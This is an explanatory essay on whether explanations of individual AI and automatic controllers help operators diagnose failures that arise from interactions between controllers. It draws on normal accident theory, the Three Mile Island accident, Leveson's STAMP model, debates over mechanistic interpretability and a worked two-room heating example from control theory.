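# Whether explaining individual AI controllers helps operators diagnose system-level interactions

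## The question and its background

Power grids, data centres and process plants depend on many automatic controllers working at once. A controller is a program or device that reads measurements and acts on a physical or computing system without waiting for a person. Engineers write the rules for most controllers by hand, but a growing share are learned controllers, whose rules come from fitting to data or from trial and error. An operator supervises the whole collection and has to step in when it misbehaves.

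The rules that AI controllers learn are hard to read, so researchers have developed methods for explaining why a controller acted as it did. Most of these methods explain one controller at a time. But some of the worst failures come from the way controllers affect one another, and good explanations of each controller may not help an operator find those failures.

A hypothetical data hall shows the difficulty. It has two aisles of servers, east and west. A learned controller, the scheduler, sends computing jobs to whichever aisle is cooler. Each aisle also has a fan controller, which speeds the fans up when the air warms and slows them when it cools, to save electricity. Air temperature lags several minutes behind the workload. On a busy afternoon, the scheduler sends its jobs east. The west aisle empties and cools, and its fans slow down. Because of the lag, the scheduler has already sent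 the east aisle too much work by the time it reads warmer than the west. The scheduler then switches to the west, where the fans are at their slowest. The swings between aisles grow until servers in one of them overheat and shut down.

The operator sees dead servers and a temperature chart that goes up and down. No controller has reported a fault, because none has one. The scheduler chose the cooler aisle every time, and the fans followed the temperature, so an accurate explanation of any one controller would confirm that it worked as intended. The cause is the loop that runs from the scheduler through the air to the fans and back. This is an interaction failure, which arises from how parts affect one another and can occur while each part does its job.

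### What diagnosis involves

Diagnosis means detecting that something is wrong, locating it, and identifying its cause well enough to choose an action. In the data hall, detection is easy once servers shut down but much harder an hour earlier, when the swings are small. Locating the problem means narrowing it to the scheduler and the fans and ruling out other equipment, for example the chilled-water plant. The problem is in the connection between the two, which no equipment list contains. Identifying the cause means seeing that a delay lets two rules, each reasonable on its own, reinforce each other. The operator can then slow the scheduler's switching or hold the fans at a fixed speed. Restarting the servers, the natural response to a server fault, would only start the cycle again.

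### Kinds of per-controller explanation

A per-controller explanation is any account of why one controller acted as it did, based only on information from that controller. Several kinds are in use, and they help with different steps of diagnosis.

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. For the scheduler's decision to send jobs east, the two aisle temperatures might score high and the length of the job queue very low. A saliency map shows these scores on an image or display. If the scheduler used a thermal camera, the map would highlight the area of the image that most influenced the decision. Both methods help operators locate a problem, because when a score is surprisingly large, the operator can check that sensor and whatever feeds it, but neither method explains why the input had the value it did.

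A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the action. For example, if the west aisle had been half a degree cooler, the jobs would have gone west. Such an explanation can be less useful for choosing an action than it looks, because it describes one decision with everything else held fixed. In the data hall, a cooler west aisle also slows the west fans.

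Reward decomposition applies to controllers that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward is usually a sum of terms, such as one for safe temperatures and one for the cost of moving jobs, and a suitably built controller keeps a separate forecast for each. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that the controller forecasts for taking action *a* in situation *s*, then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … ,

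with one component for each term. Suppose "east" scores 5 for temperature and −1 for moving cost, and "west" scores 3 and 0. East wins by 4 to 3, and the operator can see that temperature decided it. This helps to identify a cause when the trouble is a bad trade-off between goals. The forecasts depend on how the surroundings behaved during training, however. If engineers have since retuned the fans, the forecasts may be wrong, and nothing in the breakdown need reveal it.

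Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal computations to explain how it produces its outputs. For example, a researcher might find a group of units inside the scheduler that tracks how fast a temperature is changing, then switch the group off to check that the scheduler's decisions change as expected. This work can identify a fault inside a controller, but it is currently better suited to an engineer who has days to investigate than to an operator who has minutes.

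Controllers built on language models can also write a reasoning trace before acting, such as "The west aisle is warming, so move the jobs east." A trace could in principle help with any step of diagnosis, because it may mention other controllers. But it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the controller computed. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, urge scepticism and compare such explanations with those of split-brain patients, whose left hemisphere produces confident but false explanations of what the right hemisphere did.

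All these explanations help least with detection, since an operator normally opens an explanation after noticing a problem. There is some encouraging evidence that they help with the later steps when the problem lies in one machine. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simulated household robot with a module that turned its failure state into a sentence, with about 90% accuracy. Inexperienced users corrected the failure more accurately with the sentence, especially when it included context, such as that the arm could not reach an object because it was too far away. Williams and Yampolskiy also warn that a misleading explanation can delay diagnosis, and that a bare report of a malfunction is easier to work with than a wrong account of it.

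### Normal accident theory

Skepticism about explaining individual controllers draws on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) contrasts two types of accident. In a "discrete" accident, a single equipment failure, design error or operator error causes the damage, and the backup systems respond as planned. In a "normal" accident, several faults amplify one another. Perrow held that operators cannot understand a normal accident while it is happening, so they usually assume something more familiar is going on and act on that assumption.

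Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) gave the lasting definitions of component failure accidents and system accidents, which Ohio University's *Book Review* quotes. In a component failure accident, the failures follow "an anticipated sequence", while system accidents "involve the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both start with the failure of a part, but they differ in whether the designers and properly trained operators could foresee and understand what came next. A system accident is also called a "normal accident".

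Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways. The review lists typical sources, such as unfamiliar feedback loops, parts that sit close together without being neighbours in the production process, and quantities that operators must infer from indirect readings. For example, a heat exchanger may take heat from one subsystem and deliver it to another. When it fails, it disturbs both, and the operator sees two sets of symptoms mixed together. On Perrow's account, a vulnerable system may still have 90% simple interactions, compared with 99% in a safer one.

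Tight coupling means that a change in one part affects the next with little slack or delay. *Normal Accidents*, a note by the US health-care agency AHRQ, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain period once started. Perrow's example is again the reactor at Three Mile Island, whose steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in designs from other manufacturers. Coupling and the complexity of interactions vary independently. Perrow placed dams among tightly coupled systems with simple interactions, research firms among loosely coupled systems with complex ones, and nuclear plants near the extreme of both.

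System accidents are rare. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that about a tenth described accidents and that 5 to 10% of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. These are one author's estimates, but they suggest that for most failures, finding the broken part is most of the diagnosis, so an explanation of that part is clearly useful.

Perrow's definition is also narrower than "interaction failure" because it requires parts to fail, and none did in the data hall. Learned and self-adjusting controllers make such cases easier to imagine. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", a problem in adaptive controllers, which keep re-estimating the coefficients of their own model from incoming measurements. While the plant runs steadily, the measurements contain too little information to determine the coefficients, so the coefficients drift.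 After a long quiet period, the plant starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes the measurements informative again, the coefficients recover, and the plant settles. Designers could not predict this from the controller alone because it appeared only with a real plant attached. An operator who inspected the controller afterwards might well find the coefficients correct.

Some people accept Perrow's description but not his conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic, and the systems engineer Nancy Leveson has built an accident model on the premise that engineers can manage these interactions.

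### Three Mile Island as the operators saw it

The accident happened on 28 March 1979 at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor heated water in a closed, high-pressure loop, and steam generators passed the heat to a separate loop whose steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water below and steam above, kept the pressure in the reactor loop steady. A relief valve on top of it opened if the pressure rose too far, and a backup, the block valve, could close the outlet if the relief valve stuck open.

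Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, the reactor loop heated up, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down too. So far the plant was responding normally. Five seconds later, the pressure had fallen enough for the relief valve to close, and the control system cut the power that held it open. A light on the panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close.

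Other problems also distracted the crew. An operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but a shut valve on each line kept the water out. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. The crew found the shut valves after eight minutes, and the delay made no significant difference to the outcome. Meanwhile, over 100 alarms went off, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

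The water level in the pressurizer was the reading that did the most harm. No instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core. As the regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, operators judged it by the pressurizer level, which was high. That level was also rising while the pressure fell, a combination the crew had not been trained for. From about five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor was turning to steam and pushing more water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose as the core was being uncovered.

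By the time the boiling began, the operators had cut back the water that could have made up the loss. Two large pumps had started automatically two minutes into the accident and were injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. The pressurizer level was rising, and the operators had learned never to let the loop fill completely, because it would lose its cushion of steam. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission concluded that without this cut the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve.

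Several readings pointed to a leak, but the crew had a reason to discount each one. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, well above the 200°F that one emergency procedure listed as the sign of an open valve. But the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe usually ran warm, so the shift supervisor attributed the reading to the valve's brief opening at the start. About 32 minutes in, thermometers at the core outlet exceeded their 700°F maximum. The crew blamed failed instruments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.

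Someone shut the block valve at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. One operator gave investigators two explanations, that an incoming supervisor had suggested it and that the crew could think of nothing else to do. Closing the valve was correct, but the crew had apparently not yet diagnosed the problem, and without a diagnosis they did not turn the injection pumps back up for almost another hour.

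### One accident, two readings

*High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". A good deal of evidence supports this. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued the following week by the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), listed six human, design and mechanical failures. The pressurizer gauge was measuring the pressurizer correctly, but the inference from the pressurizer to the core was wrong. Perrow adds that the operators had to decide about the injection pumps before anyone could know that cutting them back was wrong. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had held up a warning memo for months because they too feared filling the loop.

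The same record also supports a simpler reading, that the crew lacked a single fact about a single part, namely that the valve was open. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. There too, the level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection. But they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious consequences followed. The misleading level reading was also possible to understand, since Nuclear Engineering International notes that two of the manufacturer's technical staff had already identified it. The President's Commission found that nobody had passed the lesson on to the utilities. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, also presents an alternative explanation to Perrow's view that some major accidents are inevitable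 for technological reasons.

Davis-Besse supports the simple reading less than it first appears to. The reactor was running at 9% of full power, so the crew had far more time, and they misread the water level just as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. Knowing about the valve would probably have ended the leak, but it would not by itself have taught anyone that the gauge can rise while the core empties.

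On either reading, the crew needed a measurement of what the relief valve did after the command, a gauge for the water in the core, or an understanding of how boiling in one vessel raises the level in another. A controller's reason for acting would not have given them any of these. A complete and faithful explanation of the valve's control logic would have been that it cut the power to the valve because the pressure fell below the set point. That explanation would have agreed with the light on the panel and, if anything, strengthened the crew's mistaken belief.

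### The claims under test

The most hopeful claim is that explanations of individual controllers reveal interactions between them. An operator in the data hall who learns that the scheduler responds to aisle temperature, and that the fans both respond to it and change it, can combine these facts to find the feedback loop. If this claim is right, people or diagnostic programs given only per-controller explanations should find interaction failures more often, or sooner, than those given none.

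A more guarded claim is that the explanations help only when operators also have other information, such as a diagram of which controllers feed which, a common clock for the controllers' logs, or measurements of how the controllers' actions affected the plant. If so, an experiment should find that explanations help operators who have such information and give little or no help to those who don't.

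The sceptical claim is that, with explanations, operators know what each controller did but still have to work out how all the explanations fit together. Ten controllers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and a loop can involve more than two controllers. The claim would be supported if operators understood each controller better but diagnosed the system no better. They might even do worse if accurate, reassuring explanations led them to rule out every controller as the source of the problem, as the indicator light at Three Mile Island led the crew to rule out the valve.

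## Arguments from accident theory for and against explaining the parts

Written out in full, the sceptical claim is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The worst failures of a system with many controllers come from interactions between the controllers, not from a fault inside one of them.
2. An explanation of one controller describes only that controller.
3. An operator who has an explanation of every controller still cannot work out the interactions.
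4. Therefore, explaining every controller leaves the operator without the cause of the worst failures.

The conclusion does not follow from premise 2 alone. Suppose one timetable shows that a train arrives at 10:05, and another shows that the bus leaves at 10:00. Neither timetable shows a missed connection, but anyone who reads both can predict one. The argument therefore needs premise 3, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

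### Premise 1: the worst failures come from interactions

Perrow's definition of a system accident requires several parts to fail. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, drops that requirement. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a condition that must always hold, such as the power being off whenever an access door is open. Automatic controllers, operators, managers and regulators all help to enforce these constraints, and an accident happens when they fail to enforce one. They can fail because a part breaks, because an outside disturbance is more than the controls can handle, or because parts that all meet their specifications interact dangerously.

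Leveson illustrates the last possibility with a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser, which removed the heat of the reaction. The programmers had instructions to make the computer respond to any fault in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving every control where it was. One day, when catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

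Every part, including the software, did what its specification required, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. The missing constraint was that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow into the reactor. Leveson turns this constraint into a rule that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

Her book *Engineering a Safer World* describes a similar loss in space. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious sensor signals, which was normal. The software treated the signals as evidence of landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early, causing the lander to crash.

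These cases show that interactions between sound parts can cause serious accidents. Premise 1 is a broader claim about where the worst failures generally come from, and the evidence for it is thin. One of the few figures comes from the steel industry, where a study by Leplat found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where two controllers shared a task or acted on the same object. Such areas made up only a small percentage of the total. Leveson, who cites the study, counts people as controllers too. The figure covers ordinary incidents in one industry, not catastrophes.

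Perrow's theory ought to offer a better test, because it implies that industries with complex interactions and tight coupling should have more accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that these industries do not. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous group, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airlines had very few crashes. He put manufacturing in the safest group, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

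Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough for other people to measure them. He conceded in a footnote that he might have judged some industries from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents, which would make the theory circular. He also rated each industry as a whole, although designs within an industry differ. For example, he classed space missions as tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues say spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs.

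This criticism weakens Perrow's ranking of industries more than it weakens premise 1, because interactions could cause most of an industry's accidents even if it has few. Counting these accidents would be difficult, since the same accident often fits more than one description. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, in Colombia, when a pilot who wanted a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the navigation computer. "R" was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for the wrong entry. One is that the pilot did not check how it would change the flight path, and an investigator who stopped there would record a human error. Another is that the code on the approach chart did not match the code in the computer, which would be recorded as an interaction if the investigator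 stopped at that explanation instead.

### Premise 2: an explanation of a part describes only that part

Leveson defends something close to premise 2 with the example of a single valve. An engineer can examine the valve to find out how reliable it is, meaning how likely it is to meet its specification over a given time. But examining the valve can't show whether the plant is acceptably safe, because that depends on what the valve connects to. A component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another, and so may a controller's rule. In the English reactor, freezing the controls would have been much less dangerous if the cooling water had already been flowing at its full rate.

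Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction for AI, between models and systems. A language model takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. A language-model system is the software around it, which chooses the words, may call other programs, and may run several models together. Mechanistic interpretability explains the model, but, they write, "Though models may think, only systems behave". They expect explanations of models to have limited use when the relation between model and system is complicated, especially when several agents interact. They compare such systems to a flock of birds or a market, which can be hard to understand by analysing each member.

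Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think this limit is permanent. They think the field settled on explaining models by historical accident, and suggest that researchers could build a new field that traces causes through whole systems. For now, premise 2 fairly describes the explanations operators are likely to get.

An explanation of one controller can reveal a good deal about the rest of the system, because every controller has some model of what it controls. That model may have only one or two variables, as in a thermostat, or far more, as for an air traffic controller. Leveson argues that system accidents most often happen when a controller's model differs from the real state of the process. In one of her examples, which she notes has happened, software raises the landing gear because its model does not reflect that the aircraft is on the ground. An explanation that exposed this error would immediately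 help a pilot who could see the runway.

The accident theory that sceptics draw on also contains a strong argument for explaining individual controllers. Leveson argues that operators need a model of the automation as well as of the process, and cites surveys in which many operators of high-tech systems did not understand how their automation worked. In the Cali crash, the pilots did not understand how the computer labelled beacons, and it did not warn them that the first beacon on its list was not the closest. A short explanation of which beacon the computer had selected, and why, might well have prevented the crash.

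This argument has limits, because an operator can spot a wrong model only by comparing it with something more accurate. At Three Mile Island, the panel light, like the valve's controller, did not register whether the valve had actually closed. Omissions are even harder to notice than errors. The data hall scheduler had correct temperatures, but its rule did not account for the fans or the delay. An explanation that lists a controller's inputs will not normally mention everything the controller left out.

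Researchers also draw the line between part and whole in different places, which explains a disagreement over mechanistic interpretability. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, complain that much research on explainable AI divides a system into pieces and fails to show how it works as a whole, and they propose mechanistic interpretability as the remedy. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make nearly the same complaint about mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and recommend that researchers study patterns of activity across a whole network instead of individual neurons and circuits.

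Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with disappointing results. In one test of saliency maps, researchers set layers of a network to random values and the maps barely changed, which suggests that the maps did not reflect what the network had learned. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons that appeared to perform one task in a large language model, but the group performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This matters to operators because interaction failures tend to involve unusual combinations of conditions.

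Kästner and Crook's paper predates the essay, so it is an opposing view and not a direct reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose paper came out in the same month as the essay, offer a partial answer. They cite evidence that some networks have learned genuine algorithms, which researchers can hope to recover. But they admit that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Hendrycks and Hiscott also treat this idea as unproven, calling it an assumption, but the two sides disagree about how much effort to put into research that depends on it.

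The dispute between mechanistic interpretability and the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer matters less to an operator with many controllers. Either approach, if it succeeds, will give a better account of one network, but neither would show how the scheduler's decisions feed back to it through the fans and the air. The comparison with weather also suits a neural network better than a plant, because a plant may have only a few dozen controllers, each with a purpose that an engineer can state.

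### Premise 3: operators cannot put the explanations together

The obvious reply to premise 3 is that the parts and their connections together determine the interactions. If engineers know each controller's rule, what it connects to, how long each effect takes and what state the plant is in, they can calculate what will happen next. For example, someone could have predicted the Mars Polar Lander crash by combining just two facts: unfolding the legs produces a signal, and the software responds to that signal by shutting off the engines. Neither fact was enough alone, so the prediction required an explanation of the software.

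However, a person can calculate what a system will do without understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know every number in a neural network, can repeat any computation exactly and can change any part, yet usually do not know how the network performs its task. Similarly, an operator could have the rule for every controller and a complete wiring diagram and still not know which of many loops was causing a problem.

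Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed argument for premise 3 in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. They write about systems in which several language-model agents plan and act together. They accept that existing methods work well for the components that perceive images or text, but doubt that an investigator with explanations from every component could work out why the system as a whole failed. They describe three obstacles to doing so.

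One obstacle is that explanations of individual controllers come in incompatible forms. A saliency map marks pixels, attention weights show which words a language model drew on most, and a log lists actions. Operators have no common scale for deciding whether the system failed because it relied on the wrong part of an image or because it chose the wrong tool. This obstacle is probably smaller in a power station or a data centre, where many controllers work with the same physical quantities and an operator can compare the temperatures given in different explanations.

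Another obstacle is that errors may surface many steps after they occur. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a mistake in perception restricts the system's reasoning two steps later and influences its choice of tool two steps after that. The visible failure comes seven steps after the original mistake. An accurate explanation of the last action could still direct the investigator to the wrong place. The problem is often worse in physical systems because heat and water take time to move.

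The remaining obstacle is that a system may handle requests from many users at once, so a failure can leave the investigator with thousands of component explanations. Events that happen at about the same time may be unrelated, and the investigator has to work out which request failed and whether it failed because of a bad decision or because several requests were competing for the same resource.

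Zhu and colleagues rely on reasoning and examples, not experiments. They conclude that explanations of the components do not together explain the system, which is true if an investigator has nothing else. But late errors and simultaneous events are hard to diagnose mainly because records are missing. A common clock would show the order of events, and a log of which output became which input would let an investigator work backwards from the failure. Zhu and colleagues call for tools that trace causes across steps, and such tools would still need information about what each component did. Their argument therefore supports the guarded claim, that explanations help operators who also have other information, at least as well as it supports the sceptical one.

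### Fifty explanations and 1,225 pairs

Even with good records, an operator may not have time to combine the explanations. Among *n* controllers there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs. With 50 controllers, the operator receives 50 explanations, but there are 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs that might interact. Reading 50 explanations at two minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes. Checking every pair at the same speed would take almost 41 hours. Some failures also need three controllers, as the one in the data hall did with its scheduler and two sets of fans, and 50 controllers form 19,600 groups of three.

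Explanations move the diagnostic gap up a level, from understanding each controller's reasons to understanding how 50 explanations fit together. A program that explained every pair of controllers would move the gap up again, because somebody would have to find the important explanations among 1,225 and then work out how they combine.

The count is a worst case, since most controllers in a real plant do not affect one another directly. If each of the 50 were directly connected to four others, only 100 pairs would remain. Engineers can also design the system to keep the number low. Leveson and colleagues describe how air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and limits how one sector can affect another. Dividing 50 controllers into five groups of ten in the same way would leave 225 pairs inside the groups and only ten connections between groups to watch.

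But a diagram reduces the count only if it shows the connections that matter. The interactions Perrow finds most troublesome run through paths that nobody planned, such as heat leaking between neighbouring machines, and a wiring diagram would leave those out. Leveson proposes looking for them before the system goes into service. The *STPA Handbook* describes a hazard analysis method based on the same ideas as STAMP, and claims that it can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. This claim comes from the method's own developer, but if it is correct even some of the time, operators could start with a short list of dangerous interactions instead of 1,225 possibilities.

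Another way to reduce the work is to have the system combine the explanations itself. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) proposes a hierarchy of subsystems that explain their behaviour to one another in a common symbolic language and use these explanations to defend their actions. Higher layers use the explanations to make better decisions, and then build a single explanation of the whole system, a mostly causal chain that a person can read in more or less detail. In a self-driving car, for example, the camera might report a pedestrian while another sensor reports an empty road. A higher layer could compare the reasons for the two reports and decide which to trust.

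Gilpin's common language would directly address the problem of incompatible forms. A causal chain might also help with errors that surface late, if the reasons are timestamped. But the scheme may not catch an interaction failure, because the higher layer looks for contradictions and there may be none. In the data hall, the scheduler's reason is that the east aisle is cooler, and the west fans' reason is that the west aisle has cooled. These reasons are both true and compatible. The higher layer could find the fault only if someone built in the fact that each controller's output becomes the other's input after a delay. Gilpin has applied earlier versions of these ideas to autonomous vehicles, but the one-page proposal reports no experiment testing the design.

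### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Premise 3 also concerns people, and some researchers think Perrow underestimated them. After his book appeared, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. These included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book from this tradition, describes them as complex systems that carried out risky operations under time pressure and "in the best cases were nearly error free". Later work listed their typical habits, which include paying close attention to small failures, refusing to settle for simple interpretations, and deferring to the people with the most expertise. If such organisations can prevent system accidents, skilled operators can manage interactions that Perrow thought were beyond them.

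Leveson and colleagues think that this reply proves less than it seems to. The researchers behind it chose organisations because they had good safety records, so they cannot show that the habits caused the records. The systems were also less complex and less tightly coupled than the researchers supposed. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept the sectors apart and left plenty of space between aircraft. The organisations also had unusually stable technology and years to learn how it behaved. La Porte and Consolini reported that the people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

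That condition is hard to meet with learned controllers, because nobody wrote their rules and the rules may change whenever engineers retrain the controllers. Explanations could help in a different role from the one sceptics attack, if operators used them during quiet periods to study the controllers and regain some of the technical knowledge that high-reliability organisations had and that operators lose with learned controllers. That study might improve a diagnosis months later, even if nobody consulted an explanation during the emergency.

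Knowing the technology is still not enough when an operator cannot see the rest of the system. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor may stop a landing. This is nearly always safe because the surrounding airspace is usually almost empty, so the sailor needs no wider information. At a busy airport, a pilot who sees danger on the runway may also abandon a landing and climb away. Leveson and colleagues report that some pilots who did so came too close to aircraft taking off from an intersecting runway. Each pilot made a reasonable decision with the information available, and a better explanation of the pilot's own aircraft would not have revealed the other one. Leveson and colleagues recommend changing the landing and take-off procedures, building new runways or redistributing traffic, so that a pilot can safely abandon a landing without knowing what every other aircraft is doing.

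## Two sound controllers that fail together: what control theory shows

Control theory makes it possible to test the sceptical argument on a plant small enough for its behaviour to be calculated exactly. If the plant has only two controllers, each following a one-line rule, an operator can have a complete and faithful explanation of both. A short calculation then shows whether those explanations would reveal a failure.

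### Two rooms and two heaters

Suppose two adjoining rooms each have a thermometer, a warm-air heater and a controller that reads only its own room's thermometer. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be how many degrees rooms 1 and 2 are above their target temperatures, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the outputs of their heaters relative to normal settings. A negative *y* means the room is too cold. One extra unit of output from a heater eventually warms its own room by one degree.

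Some of the warm air goes through the ducts into the other room. The cross-gain, *a*, is the number of degrees that the same extra unit eventually adds next door. One unit of time is ten minutes, which is roughly how long a room takes to respond. The temperatures then follow two equations:

d*y*₁/d*t* = −*y*₁ + *u*₁ + *a* *u*₂

d*y*₂/d*t* = −*y*₂ + *a* *u*₁ + *u*₂

The left-hand side of each is the rate at which the temperature is changing. The term −*y*₁ is there because a warmer room loses heat faster. Control engineers write the same pair of equations more compactly:

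*y* = (1/(*s* + 1)) · [[1, *a*], [*a*, 1]] · *u*

*y* stands for the two room temperatures and *u* for the two heater outputs. The square brackets hold a table with a row for each room and a column for each heater. *s* means "take the rate of change", and the factor 1/(*s* + 1) represents the room's gradual response.

Each controller adjusts its heater at a rate proportional to the error in its own room:

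d*u*₁/d*t* = −*k* *y*₁ and d*u*₂/d*t* = −*k* *y*₂

The controller's gain, *k*, is 1 here, so the heater's output is a running total of past errors. Engineers call this integral action. Integral action is popular in industry because the controller keeps adjusting until the error is zero.

To find out whether a disturbance dies away, we can assume that it changes over time as *e*^(*st*), where *e* is about 2.718. The rate of change of this expression is *s* times the expression itself, so the equations above turn into ordinary algebra. The disturbance shrinks if *s* is negative and grows if *s* is positive. If *s* is complex, the disturbance also oscillates, and the real part of *s* determines whether the oscillation shrinks or grows.

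Suppose first that only controller 1 is running and heater 2 stays at its normal setting. Putting the controller's rule into the equation for room 1 gives

*s*² + *s* + 1 = 0,

and the solutions are −0.5 ± 0.87*i*. The real part is negative, so the disturbance shrinks by a factor of *e* every two time units, or 20 minutes. Controller 2 behaves in the same way when it runs alone. An engineer who tested either controller with the other switched off would find nothing wrong.

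When both controllers run, the equations are easiest to solve for the sum and difference of the two temperatures. The characteristic equation is *s*² + *s* + (1 + *a*) = 0 for the sum and *s*² + *s* + (1 − *a*) = 0 for the difference. For any positive *a* the sum settles, but the difference settles only if *a* is less than 1.

Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and a draught leaves room 1 one degree too warm and room 2 one degree too cold. The solutions for the difference are −0.5 ± 0.5*i*. Both temperatures overshoot their targets by about 0.2 degrees but are within 0.01 degrees of them after 100 minutes.

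Suppose a builder now rearranges the ducts, so that *a* becomes 1.2 and each heater warms the neighbouring room more than its own. One solution for the difference is now about +0.17, so the difference grows by a factor of *e* every 5.9 time units, or about an hour. After the same draught, the rooms at first seem to recover, and half an hour later each is only 0.24 degrees from its target. They then drift apart, and after two hours each is a degree off again. After three hours and 20 minutes the error is almost four degrees, and it keeps growing until a heater reaches its limit.

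One round of corrections shows why. Room 1 is too warm, so controller 1 removes a unit of heat, which cools room 1 by one degree and room 2 by 1.2. Room 2 is too cold, so controller 2 adds a unit, which warms room 2 by one degree and room 1 by 1.2. Room 1 ends up 0.2 degrees warmer and room 2 0.2 degrees colder. Both errors have grown, so both controllers correct harder.

### Identical explanations for a healthy and a failing system

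A faithful explanation of controller 1 might read: "Room 1 is 0.4 degrees above its target, so heater 1's output is falling by 0.4 units every ten minutes." A feature attribution would give the whole score to room 1's thermometer. A counterfactual explanation would be that the output would have stayed constant if the room had been on target. A researcher who inspected the controller's internals would find a single component that adds up past errors.

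These explanations are all correct, but none of them changes whether *a* is 0.5 or 1.2, because *a* does not appear in either controller's rule. In both cases, an operator who reads the two controllers' explanations just after the draught will learn that room 1 is too warm, so heater 1 is going down, and that room 2 is too cold, so heater 2 is going up. Even combined, the explanations do not contain *a*, the one number that separates a healthy system from a failing one.

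A log of the explanations over several hours does differ between the two cases, because the temperatures in it differ. When *a* is 1.2, controller 1's log shows it turning heater 1 down for hours while room 1 gets warmer. An operator would see from this that something is wrong, but sunshine through a window or a reversed heater connection could produce a similar log. The general reason, according to chemical engineering slides from the University of California, Santa Barbara, is that the effect of a controller's action on its own measurement depends on whether the other controllers are running. One controller's record therefore mixes the behaviour of its own equipment with that of its neighbours.

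Three other kinds of information would help the operator tell the cases apart. The most direct is the cross-gain, which is how much each heater warms the other room. To measure it for heater 1, the operator can switch both controllers to manual, raise heater 1 by one unit and wait about half an hour. If room 2 warms more than room 1, the interaction between the controllers is the cause.

A chart showing both temperatures would also help, and the operator could read it without intervening in the system. When *a* is 1.2, the temperatures drift from their targets by about the same amount in opposite directions, so their average stays close to normal. Cold weather or a failing fuel supply would usually push both temperatures the same way. Two separate charts would contain the same data, but the operator would have to notice that the movements match.

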